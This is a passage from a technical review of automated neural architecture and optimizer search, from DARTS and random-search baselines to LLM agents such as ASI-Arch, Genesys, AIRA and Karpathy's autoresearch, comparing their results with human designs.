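- zero: −2 × ⅓ × (0 − 2) = +4/3

A step of size 0.75 against these slopes changes the scores to 0, 1 and −1. The weights become about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the blend rises from 2 to 3.15. More steps would bring the blend closer to 4. When the search ends, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest weight, which here is squaring.

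That last step can go wrong. If the right answer were 3, weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 would produce it, but keeping only the squaring operation would give 4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between the blend and the final design. Other researchers later found that DARTS sometimes fills a cell with connections that pass their input along unchanged, and the resulting network performs badly.

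In a real search, most operations have their own weights, and computing an exact slope for the scores would require retraining those weights after every change. DARTS instead simulates one training step and measures the validation loss after it. Leaving out that step made the search faster but raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 2.76% to 3.00%. Updating the scores on separate validation data mattered more. When Liu and colleagues alternated updates to the scores and weights as before but used all the data for both, the error was 4.16%, worse than their random-search baseline. DARTS took four GPU-days, compared with 2,000 for the earlier reinforcement-learning search for cells and 3,150 for a search by evolution.

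### Random search comes close

Liu and colleagues' random-search baseline, which briefly trained 24 random designs and then fully trained the best, had an error of 3.29%. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, suspected that a better version of random search would close the gap, so they tried two in the same search space as DARTS. One started training hundreds of random designs and stopped the weaker ones early. The other used shared weights, as ENAS does, but no controller or scores. It trained the shared weights on a new random design for each batch of data, used them to rate thousands of other random designs, and retrained the best from scratch.

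| Method, in the same search space | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as Liu and colleagues ran it | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2.76% |

The best random-search result on Penn Treebank was partly luck, since a second run with new seeds gave 56.5. But the published results for other methods often came from a single run. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 recent papers on architecture search and found that none had released enough material for its results to be reproduced exactly. A human-designed recurrent network with an improved output layer scored 54.4, better than every method in the table.

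In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran each search ten times and compared the results with an even weaker baseline, single designs drawn at random with no selection. On Penn Treebank, the random designs had an average validation perplexity of 60.1, where lower is better. ENAS averaged 59.9, DARTS 60.6 and NAO 62.0. On CIFAR-10, all three searches beat the random designs, but by less than half a percentage point.

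They traced part of the problem to weight sharing. In a space of only 32 recurrent cells, they trained every cell separately ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and compared the true ranking with the one that shared weights gave. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 when they match and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was −0.004 for the recurrent cells and 0.195 in a space of image networks, so a search that relies on such rankings has very little information about which designs are better.

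Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, found another reason why random designs did well. They trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, which all scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. Even a deliberately worse set of operations lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. Changes to the training procedure, such as longer training and more varied images, raised it by over three points. Much of the published progress therefore came from people, who had designed both the training procedure and the way the cells fitted together.

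Supporters of automated search had some good evidence, though Pham and colleagues' own test was weak. Their chosen cell had a much better perplexity than a random cell (55.8 against 81.2), but they had trained only one random cell, and the results of Yu and colleagues suggest that it was unusually bad. Elsken and colleagues describe a better comparison, in which random search, evolution and reinforcement learning explored the same search space. Random search had an error of about 4% and the other two about 3.5%, a small but consistent gap. Yu and colleagues also found that searches clearly beat random sampling of image networks when each candidate had its own weights, which suggests that searches did poorly with shared weights more because of the sharing than because of the search methods.

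Random search also benefits from a narrow space. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) points out that the strong random results came from spaces already known to contain mostly good designs. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) tested this in a series of larger and harder spaces. Random search was given 15 to 30 fully trained networks, which took about as much computation as one run of the efficient search. The efficient search won by a substantial margin on some large, realistic tasks, but not all. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020) likewise concludes that random search can eventually find any good design but takes more computation. The criticism is therefore strongest for the narrow spaces in which ENAS and DARTS became known.

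### Searching for a better transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) applied evolution to a much larger space of around 10¹¹⁵ possible designs. The first population consisted of copies of the ordinary transformer rather than random networks, so the search began with a design that people had already refined. To save computation, the search trained each new candidate only briefly at first, and gave it more training only if it was doing better than the current average.

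The winning design added convolutions and parallel branches to the transformer's layers. In English-to-German translation, it matched the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. At about 7 million parameters, it beat the ordinary transformer by 0.7 points on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. In tests by Tay and colleagues, this advantage had disappeared by the time models reached two to three billion parameters.

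*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes a lower-level search for language models. An evolutionary algorithm edited a transformer's program directly, changing basic operations such as additions and multiplications instead of choosing from a set list of layers. Two of its changes accounted for most of the gain. One squares the output of ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −2 gives 0. The other adds a short convolution after the query, key and value matrices, so that each token's query, for example, also draws on the queries just before it.

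At 500 million parameters, Primer needed about a quarter of the training computation of the original T5, a Google transformer, to reach the same quality. At 1.9 billion parameters, it needed about a third as much as an ordinary transformer to do equally well on tasks with one example in the prompt. The researchers tested Primer in more than one codebase, which partly answers the concern of Fedus and colleagues that improvements often fail to carry over from one codebase to another. These savings are the best evidence from this period that a program could improve on the transformer, although the largest models tested were far smaller than those leading laboratories trained.

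### Searching for the training algorithm

The searches described so far did not change the training algorithm. Real, Liang and colleagues tried to find a complete one in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). Their candidates were short programs with three parts: one to set up the memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. All the programs started empty. The evolutionary search could insert, remove or change simple mathematical operations, and the only measure of success was accuracy on small classification problems. Because the problems were small, one processor core could test thousands of programs a second.

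From this start, evolution rediscovered linear models and then two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. On simplified CIFAR-10 problems with two classes, it also found tricks that people had invented, such as averaging the weights over time and adding noise to the input. Random search fell further behind evolution as the problems got harder, the opposite of what happened in the narrow spaces. But the final programs were only slightly better than a standard two-layer network, and evolution had needed an enormous number of trials to get roughly as far as human researchers had in the 1980s.

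Another approach keeps most of training as it is and learns only the update rule. Metz, Harrison and colleagues did this in *VeLO* (2022). VeLO is a neural network that receives the slopes and some statistics about the training run, and outputs the change to make to each parameter. To train it, the researchers had slightly different versions of VeLO train thousands of small models, and moved its weights towards the versions that reached lower losses. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, or over 300 years on one of Google's AI chips. On half of 83 test problems, VeLO was more than four times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate, and VeLO needed no tuning.

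VeLO performed worse outside its training conditions. Its developers reported trouble with models above about 500 million parameters and with very long runs. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent test in which VeLO was no faster than well-chosen competitors and did have an important setting to tune. Laboratories did not adopt it for large language models, which have far more than 500 million parameters.

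Chen, Liang and colleagues got a more practical result in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) by searching for a short formula instead of training a network. An evolutionary search started from the code for Adam and edited it, using about 3,000 TPU-days. The researchers then removed the parts of the winning program that made no difference and named the result Lion. In the table, w is one weight, g is its current slope, η is the learning rate, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old slopes fade. The table leaves out weight decay and a correction Adam makes early in training.

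| | Adam | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Average the slopes | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g | c ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g |
| Average their squares | v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² | (not needed) |
| Change the weight | w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) | w ← w − η · sign(c) |
| Store the average for next time | (m, from the first row) | m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g |

The sign function returns +1 for any positive number and −1 for any negative one, so Lion moves every weight by the same distance. Adam moves a weight less when its slope is inconsistent. (The tiny number ε in Adam only prevents division by zero.) If a slope swings between positive and negative values with a typical size of 1 but an average of 0.1, Adam takes a step of about 0.1η and Lion takes a full step of η. This is why Lion needs a smaller learning rate. Lion also stores one running average per parameter instead of Adam's two, which saves storing about 124 million numbers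 for GPT-2 small.

Lion's inventors reported that it cut the computation for training some image models by up to five times, with smaller gains on language. MosaicML trained its open language model MPT-7B with Lion in 2023, and Google used it in a search advertising system. But *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) found that well-tuned Adam and Lion performed about equally. Many open models have instead replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that people designed.

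The most recent of these results is in reinforcement learning, where a network acts in an environment such as a game and a rule changes the network in response to the rewards. Researchers normally decide what the network should predict, such as its future reward, and what target each prediction should move towards. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a second network to set the targets. The game-playing network also made extra predictions that nobody had assigned a meaning, and the second network could use them in whatever way helped.

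The outer loop worked by gradient descent. Many copies of the game-playing network learned from the second network's targets. The researchers worked back through several updates to calculate how those targets affected later rewards, then adjusted the second network to raise the rewards. The resulting rule, DiscoRL, was trained on 57 Atari games and beat the best human-designed rules on those games. It also beat them on ProcGen, a set of games not used in its discovery. A version trained on more varied environments did better still. People had chosen the general form of the rule and the information it received, so the result again depended on the search space they had set. DeepMind released the rule's code and weights, but no leading laboratory has publicly reported using it to train a language model.

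### What engineers adopted

The most widely used design found by automated search, the activation function Swish, is also one of the smallest. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le reported it in *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) as the best function their search had found. Swish multiplies a number x by a factor between zero and one that rises smoothly with x. Other researchers had already proposed nearly the same function by hand. Shazeer later combined Swish with a gate, and that combination became standard in language models. Solar Open and the four models its developers compared it to all use it.

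Squared ReLU has also spread to NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 language models and the NanoGPT speedrun. Kimi Linear uses short convolutions on queries, keys and values in its recurrent-style layers, but these more likely came from earlier work on recurrent layers than from Primer.

Automated search produced its most successful complete architectures in image recognition. EfficientNet (Tan and Le, 2019) enlarged a small network found by search and became a common choice. MobileNetV3, designed for phones, combined automated search with manual changes. Search suits phones because phone makers care about a model's delay on a particular chip, and a program can measure that directly for thousands of candidates. Phone models are also small, so the models tested during the search can be nearly the same size as the final one.

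Language models had neither advantage. An engineer can replace an activation function by changing a line of code and test it the same day, but a complete new architecture or a learned optimizer faces the software and scale obstacles described in the previous section.

### The case for learning everything

Some researchers concluded that automated search needed more freedom and more computing power. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general argument in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but in each field a more general approach eventually won because it made better use of growing computing power, through search or learning. Sutton advised researchers to build in only methods for making discoveries, and to leave out what people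 have already discovered.

Clune applied similar reasoning to all of AI research in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms. In Clune's description, most researchers try to identify the components of intelligence one at a time, and someone will then have to fit perhaps hundreds of them together. Clune proposed instead to automate the design of architectures, the design of learning algorithms, and the creation of learning environments. Learned image features had already replaced hand-designed ones, and Clune expected the same to happen to hand-designed architectures. Evolution on Earth shows that a simple process can produce general intelligence without a designer.

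Evolution also had billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and nobody knows how much of that computation a more efficient process could avoid. Clune accepted that the approach would need a great deal of computing power. Brooks, a roboticist, raised a different objection in *A Better Lesson* (2019), a reply to Sutton. He pointed out that convolutional networks were among the great successes of learning, but people had designed them to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks thought human ingenuity was still needed, but now to design the architecture rather than the features.

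The searches of this period fit both views to some extent. DiscoRL improved when it had more environments to learn from, as Sutton and Clune would expect. But the most useful discoveries came from searches that started with a good human design, such as the transformer or Adam, and changed a small part of it. AutoML-Zero started with almost nothing and rediscovered a small network that was already known. A wider search space can contain better designs, but they make up a smaller share of the candidates, and none of these programs could read the research literature to identify which candidates were worth trying.

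## What changes when AI agents propose the architectures?

Language models learn from research papers and published code, so they start a search with some idea of which designs are worth trying. They also write code, so they can search every program that turns one set of vectors into another, rather than a fixed list of options. The controller that Zoph and Le built could only give a filter a height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, while an agent can write a kind of layer that nobody listed in advance, run it and read the results.

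AutoML-Zero also searched over programs, but it made random edits, and most random edits break a program or do nothing useful. A language model's proposals are usually sensible enough to be worth training, which makes a search over code practical. Using a language model also creates new problems, because its code may contain a mistake that makes a design look better than it is, and the design may be a familiar one under a new name.

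### Propose, test and select

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, works in a cycle. A program assembles a prompt that includes promising earlier solutions. Two Gemini models then write new versions. The faster model supplies a wide range of ideas, and the stronger one supplies fewer but better suggestions. Automatic evaluators run and score each version and store it in a database. An evolutionary algorithm then picks programs from the database for the next prompts.

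Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up a kernel that Gemini models use to split large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces. The new version was 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used attention kernel by up to 32.5%, and it reduced the time needed to optimize kernels from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, an AI system had made the training of its own successors slightly faster. But a faster kernel does the same calculation as before, so Gemini's architecture didn't change.

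A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the AlphaEvolve system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. It mentioned progress on "neural network building blocks" without giving details, and reported that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers.

Kernels suit this cycle because a program can check a kernel's output and time it almost immediately. A new architecture has to be trained before it can be scored. The first large attempts to apply the cycle to architectures therefore used very small models, and one of them focused on finding a substitute for attention that needs less compute.

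### Linear attention

Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Linear attention replaces softmax with a function φ that the layer applies to queries and keys separately. Leaving out a normalising factor, the output for token t is then:

oₜ = Σᵢ (φ(qₜ) · φ(kᵢ)) vᵢ = Sₜ φ(qₜ)

where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ φ(kₜ)ᵀ

The sum runs over all tokens up to t. The current query appears in every term, so the program can take it outside the sum and add up the rest as it goes. The running total S is a matrix of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of work however long the text is. For a head the size of those in GPT-2 small, S would hold 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. Ordinary attention at GPT-2's full context of 1,024 tokens stores 131,072 numbers per head.

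The drawback is that everything the layer remembers shares one small matrix, so new entries blur old ones. DeltaNet, a human-designed version, looks up what the memory already returns for a key and writes only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ

Here k is the key after processing, and β, which the layer computes from the token, sets how strongly the layer writes to memory. Suppose the memory is a single number, the key is 1, and the stored value is 3. If the next token brings the value 5 under the same key, plain linear attention adds the two values and stores 8. DeltaNet with β = 1 adds only the difference between 5 and 3, so it stores 5. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, also lets old contents fade. Mamba2, from a related family called state-space models, has a fixed-size memory too.

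### Inside ASI-Arch

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that looked for improvements on DeltaNet. Its three modules, the Researcher, the Engineer and the Analyzer, share a store of results. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 models did the writing and reasoning in the main run.

The Researcher takes one of the ten best designs so far as a parent and is also given four designs ranked 11th to 50th. It writes the code for a new layer and a short explanation of the idea in a single pass, because a separate programmer working from a description tends to drift from the intended design. Another language model compares the explanation with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects superficial variants. A further check looks for code faults, such as a mask that lets a token receive information from later tokens.

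The Engineer then trains the network. If the program crashes, a debugging agent reads the error log and repairs the code. A monitor stops any run that is less than half as fast as DeltaNet. ASI-Arch also discards designs with a training loss more than 10% below DeltaNet's, since such a model probably has access to the tokens it should be predicting. That rule would also discard a real improvement of that size, although the successful small designs lowered the loss by at most 6%.

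Each surviving design gets a fitness score:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge]

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so one exceptional result cannot dominate the score. The judge is a language model that rates a design's novelty, efficiency and elegance from 1 to 10. Xu and colleagues fixed DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. With a standard curve, DeltaNet would get 0.5, 0.5 and 0.44, which average to a fitness of 0.48. A design with the same measurements but a rating of 8 would get 0.59.

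The judge's rating therefore counts for a third of the score, and its influence grows during the search. After about 900 experiments, the best designs had reached the flat part of the curve, where further reductions in loss barely change the total. Xu and colleagues intended this to steer the later search towards variety. They point out that the judge's ratings kept rising, but ratings would also rise if the Researcher were learning to produce designs the judge rates highly.

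Finally, the Analyzer compares the design with its parent and siblings, which differ from it in only a few components, and records what probably helped. It then uses the design's weaknesses as a query to search about 150 notes that the team prepared from roughly 100 papers on linear attention. The three closest notes go to the Researcher for the next round.

### From 1,773 small models to five larger ones

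| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 trials, of which 1,350 passed |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 trials, of which 105 passed |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 trials |

The exploration stage used about 10,000 GPU-hours, or less than six per design, and the whole project used about 20,000. A small design had to beat DeltaNet both on the measurements and in the judge's rating to pass. At 340 million parameters, the team added a stricter test for leaks, which changed the later tokens and checked whether anything the network computed for the earlier ones changed too. Xu and colleagues describe the 105 designs that passed this stage as state of the art, which here means the best of their kind in a controlled comparison at that size.

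The small models were more useful for identifying designs that would help than for ranking them, as Zhao and colleagues also found with human designs. A design called HyenaMAFR had the highest average benchmark score of the 105 at 20 million parameters, 40.69, but scored an unremarkable 43.38 at 340 million. The best design at 340 million, with 44.58, had scored only 37.03 at 20 million, barely ahead of Gated DeltaNet.

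Xu and colleagues found that the number of best-in-class designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and they conclude that more compute reliably produces more discoveries. But the number would grow the same way if designs passed a fixed threshold at a steady rate without getting any better. They also show that the average loss and benchmark scores of the 50 best designs were still improving late in the run, which is more useful evidence.

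### How much better than DeltaNet?

The best of the five finalists, FusionGatedFIRNet, sends each token's information along several paths, some covering nearby words and others the whole text. Each path has its own gate, so several can stay open together. With softmax, the weights must add up to one, so raising one path's weight would lower the others. The average scores below are percentages of correct answers, and perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text (lower is better).

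| Design | 8 benchmarks used in the search | 6 new benchmarks | All 14 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| Average of the five finalists | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 | 16.18 |

The five finalists gained an average of 0.56 points over DeltaNet, more than Mamba2's gain of 0.34. FusionGatedFIRNet gained 0.97 points, nearly three times as much as Mamba2, but that compares the best of the five with a single design.

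Their average gain was 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and 0.29 on the new ones. Some of that drop is expected when a search picks designs partly for their scores on particular tests. That selection can't explain all of it, because Mamba2 wasn't selected this way and still went from 0.71 points ahead on the first group to 0.13 behind on the second.

Gated DeltaNet's score suggests that the accuracy averages may be noisy. Its inventors built it to improve on DeltaNet, and here it has better perplexity, but its average accuracy is 0.58 points lower. Two benchmarks account for the entire deficit, and on the other twelve it leads by about 0.29 points. One of the two is a reading test with 120 questions, so a gap of five points is only six answers. Xu and colleagues give one result per design and no error range. If chance can move an average by half a point, Mamba2's 0.34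 is almost uninformative and 0.97 is suggestive at best.

Perplexity is better evidence because it averages over a great many predictions instead of a few hundred answers. All five finalists beat all three human designs on it, though in one case by only 0.01. So ASI-Arch probably found real improvements for a fixed amount of text.

The advantage is less clear for a fixed amount of computing time. The finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory, compared with DeltaNet's 11. DeltaNet could have trained on 18 to 22 billion tokens in the time a finalist took to train on 15 billion. Nobody has reported how the designs perform after equal training time, which an engineer choosing between them would want to know.

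Most of the ideas were not new. A language model attributed 51.7% of the components across all designs to the human papers, 38.2% to lessons from earlier experiments and 10.1% to the system's own invention. In the 105 best designs, the invented share was lower, at 6.6%, while the share from experiments rose to 44.8%. The best designs also relied more on gates and convolutions than the others. These figures depend on how one language model classified another's explanations, but they suggest that ASI-Arch did best when it combined known parts and learned from its own results.

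The system also summarised its best designs as general rules and used them to rewrite three other architectures with 340 million parameters. GLA's average score rose by 2.05 points. Mamba2's rose by 0.35 and HGRN2's by 0.14, but these two gains are too small to mean much without repeated runs.

### Genesys and its ladder of sizes

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes a similar system, Genesys, developed at the Allen Institute for AI. Genesys started with five human designs, including the GPT-style transformer and Mamba2, and stored each as a tree of units such as an attention block. An agent could replace one unit, combine units from two designs or, about one time in twenty, start from scratch. A second agent reviewed the proposal and sent it back until it was good enough.

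Genesys writes its code one unit at a time and keeps each unit that passes automatic checks for problems such as information leaking from later tokens. This reduces the amount of code the model has to write. Suppose a design has ten units and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It would get all ten right in a single attempt only 11% of the time, so it would need about nine full attempts on average, or 93 units of code. If it keeps the correct units and rewrites only the failures, it needs an average of 12.5 units. In tests on 100 proposals, Genesys produced valid code for 92%, compared with about 6% for a model that wrote each design in one piece. Without the automatic checks, Genesys produced valid code for 30%.

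Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them. The team planned to train 1,000 models with 14 million parameters, then fewer at each larger size, down to 5 models with 350 million. Designs advanced to larger sizes based on their results.

Cheng and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Over the first 300 designs, average performance rose by 4.10 points with the full system, by 3.37 without access to research papers and by 2.20 without the results of training runs. When agents could modify only the five original designs rather than build on new ones, performance hardly rose. Feedback from experiments therefore helped more than the library, even though people had selected its 297 papers.

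At 350 million parameters, the best of five new designs beat the best of five human designs on 6 of 9 benchmarks, with the best chosen separately for each benchmark. If all ten designs were equally good, each group would have an even chance of winning each benchmark, and the new group would win six or more about a quarter of the time. The best new design averaged 61.81 overall, and the best human design, the GPT-style transformer, averaged 61.78. As a group, the human designs averaged 60.8 and the new ones 60.2. Genesys matched a good human design, but there is no sign in these results that it found a better one.

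### Meta's AIRA

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two jobs that Meta's researchers gave their agents. In the first, called AIRA-Compose, eleven agents had 24 hours to find good arrangements of existing building blocks, including attention and Mamba layers. This is much closer to picking from a list than ASI-Arch's task was, and it builds on a problem that *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had approached with a conventional search program. The list is still long, because even with only two kinds of block, a stack of 32 layers has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible arrangements.

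The agents tested models with a few million parameters, and the most promising designs were then scaled up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. This produced 14 architectures. At 1 billion parameters, with a fixed amount of training text, the transformer AIRAformer-D improved accuracy on downstream tasks by 2.4% over the architecture of Llama 3.2, an open model that Meta released in 2024. AIRAhybrid-D, which mixes attention with Mamba layers, improved it by 3.8%. The designs also beat the best ones Composer had found. Part of the hybrid's larger gain may come from mixing the two kinds of layer, which people had already found to work well.

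In AIRA-Design, 20 agents had to write new attention mechanisms for long texts. Their best designs came within 2.3% of the human record on matching documents and 2.6% on classifying text. (The agents also worked on training scripts, where the architecture is only one of many things to adjust.) So Meta's agents beat a standard human design when they rearranged known blocks, but fell slightly short of the best human designs when they wrote new ones.

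### Familiar patterns

A language model's knowledge of the literature can also narrow a search. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a language model often repeated familiar patterns when it wrote complete image networks. Their alternative, LLMasTool, stores a network as a tree. An ordinary algorithm decides what kind of edit to make and where, and the language model fills in only the details.

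In one set of tests, each method tried 100 networks, starting from a design small enough to run on a phone, which had an accuracy of 24.2% after brief training. Accuracy rose to 28.6% when the model wrote code, and levelled off at 33.4% when it chose edits to the tree instead. The full system, in which the algorithm made most of the decisions and recorded which kinds of edit had worked, reached 40.8%.

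Much of that gain came from human work. LLMasTool could use more than 1,400 modules that a program had extracted from public code, and without most of them its accuracy was only 33.2%. The language model was also small, with 8 billion parameters, so a leading model might have done much better on its own.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) found a similar plateau with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its system, AgentNAS, the model first proposes up to 160 networks. The system then turns the best one into a frame with up to 20 slots, and the model writes up to eight interchangeable parts for each slot. A conventional evolutionary search tries combinations of the parts.

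AgentNAS beat every published baseline on 11 of 17 small tasks, and the language model's design alone did so on 10. The proposals improved quickly and then stalled. In several cases, switching to conventional search at that point did better than asking for more proposals with the same total budget. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the process ten times on six tasks, the conventional search brought a statistically significant gain on three, while the average result became slightly worse on the other three. Only one of the gains would remain significant after a strict correction for running six tests, so the evidence for switching is weaker than the evidence that the proposals level off.

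Random search did about as well as evolution in the final stage, much as it had in the narrow search spaces of 2019. The results depended on who had built the space. On a task with tiled photographs, 160 random picks from the space built by the language model led to an error of 11%, while 1,000 random picks from a very broad space built by people led to 69%. However, weaker language models sometimes produced defective parts.

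The model's architecture designs also mattered more than its choice of training settings. On the same task, 160 trials that tuned only the training settings of its first network lowered the error from 70% to 57%, while 160 trials that could also change the architecture lowered it to 11%. In another task, Jeong and colleagues gave the model only unlabelled arrays of numbers, without telling it what they represented. The model identified them as chess positions and designed a network with a separate branch for each type of piece.

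Later work has found the same mixture of skill and conservatism. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compares methods from widely used agents with human methods on a range of open-ended AI tasks. The agents occasionally matched or beat the best human result, and most of their methods recombined choices people had already made. Human researchers recombine too, as Moonshot did in Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a high share of borrowed parts is weak evidence that agents are worse at design. Their unreliability is a more serious limit, because failed attempts still cost money.

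### Which steps people still did

| System | Work the system did | Work people did |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Proposed, coded, tested and selected programs | Chose the problems, defined the scores and put the results to use |
| ASI-Arch | Proposed, coded, trained and analysed small models | Chose DeltaNet as the starting point, collected the papers, wrote the fitness formula and filters, and chose designs to scale up |
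| Genesys | Proposed, reviewed and coded designs, and chose which to train at each size | Chose the five starting designs, the library, the benchmarks and the budget for each size |
| AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design | Arranged blocks or wrote new mechanisms, and tested them | Defined the building blocks, the design space and the evaluation |
| LLMasTool | Chose and applied edits, trained the networks and kept score | Wrote the rules for editing, and set the starting network and size limits |
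| AgentNAS | Designed a network, its training settings and a search space, then searched it | Chose the tasks, the measures, the search algorithm and the budget |

A model can already do some of the human work in the table. Xu and colleagues later had GPT-5.5 assemble the collection of papers for ASI-Arch. Across 120 results, the best total score was 2.55 with the model's collection and 2.52 with the human one. A repeat with the human collection gave 2.43. The two runs with the same collection differed more than the first two scores did, so these results don't show that either collection is better.

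The pipeline around the language model has been harder to replace. When Xu and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system similar to AlphaEvolve, with the same model, 8% of its attempts produced a usable architecture, compared with 37% in ASI-Arch. The difference came from checks, debugging steps and memory that people had built. A capable agent could probably write such a pipeline, but none of these experiments tested this.

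People also continued to define success. The instructions included in *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), which describes a more recent system, tell the design agent to assume that better designs exist, but the task, the evaluator and the measure stay fixed. The largest architecture tested in any of these projects had 3 billion parameters, the size at which HybridNorm, a human design, had failed.

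## Can AI agents beat human researchers at improving a training run?

AI agents can beat human researchers on small budgets. In May 2026, an agent set a public record after reading people's published work. Without internet access, the best agent so far closed about four-fifths of the gap between a standard baseline and the human record. No agent has yet been credited with an idea as influential as the Muon optimizer.

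This comparison is more direct than the ones for new architectures because agents and people can start from the same code and aim for the same validation loss, and people have left a public history of what worked. The task is also broader, since contestants may change more than the architecture.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the AI agent may not change it. The second, about 630 lines of code, contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and the agent may change any of it. The third is a page of instructions that a person writes in plain English. According to an explainer by Data Science Dojo, a training company, the agent repeats a cycle in which it reads the instructions and the code, makes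 an edit, and trains for five minutes. It keeps the edit if the validation score improves and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

The score is a form of validation loss called bits per byte:

bits per byte = total loss on the validation text / (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

An agent could lower the loss per token just by switching to shorter tokens, because each one is easier to guess. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text prevents this. For text that averages 4.5 bytes per token, a loss of 3.28 per token is 3.28 / (0.693 × 4.5), or about 1.05 bits per byte.

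Under the five-minute limit, a slower design gets fewer training steps, which makes the test fair in a way that the comparison of ASI-Arch's finalists was not. The limit also favours changes that help early in training, which may not help in a long run.

Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which cut its training time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Training time here means the time the model takes to match OpenAI's original GPT-2 on 22 benchmarks. GPT-2 took 168 hours to train in 2019, on older chips. The gain on a larger model makes it unlikely that the agent had mostly kept lucky results.

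The changes were small. Several fixed things Karpathy had forgotten or never tuned: attention spread too evenly over the text, a missing penalty on some of the learned vectors, badly chosen constants in Adam, the weight decay schedule, and the scale of the random starting weights. The agent improved on an expert's code, but no person spent the same two days on it for comparison.

Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of automated searches. Karpathy called earlier neural architecture search "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. The loop of proposing changes, testing them and keeping the improvements is indeed old, and a conventional search could have found better constants for the Adam optimizer. But someone would first have had to list those settings for the search, and Karpathy had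 overlooked some of them.

### Time and steps in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Muon set its first record, has a much longer history of human work. Its tracks have different rules.

| Track | What contestants may change | Target loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124 million parameters at the start) | Almost anything except the data | 3.28 | Time on eight H100 chips |
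| Medium (350 million at the start) | Almost anything except the data | 2.92 | Time on eight H100 chips |
| Optimizer (124 million) | The optimizer, its settings and schedules, and the starting weights | 3.28 | Number of training steps |

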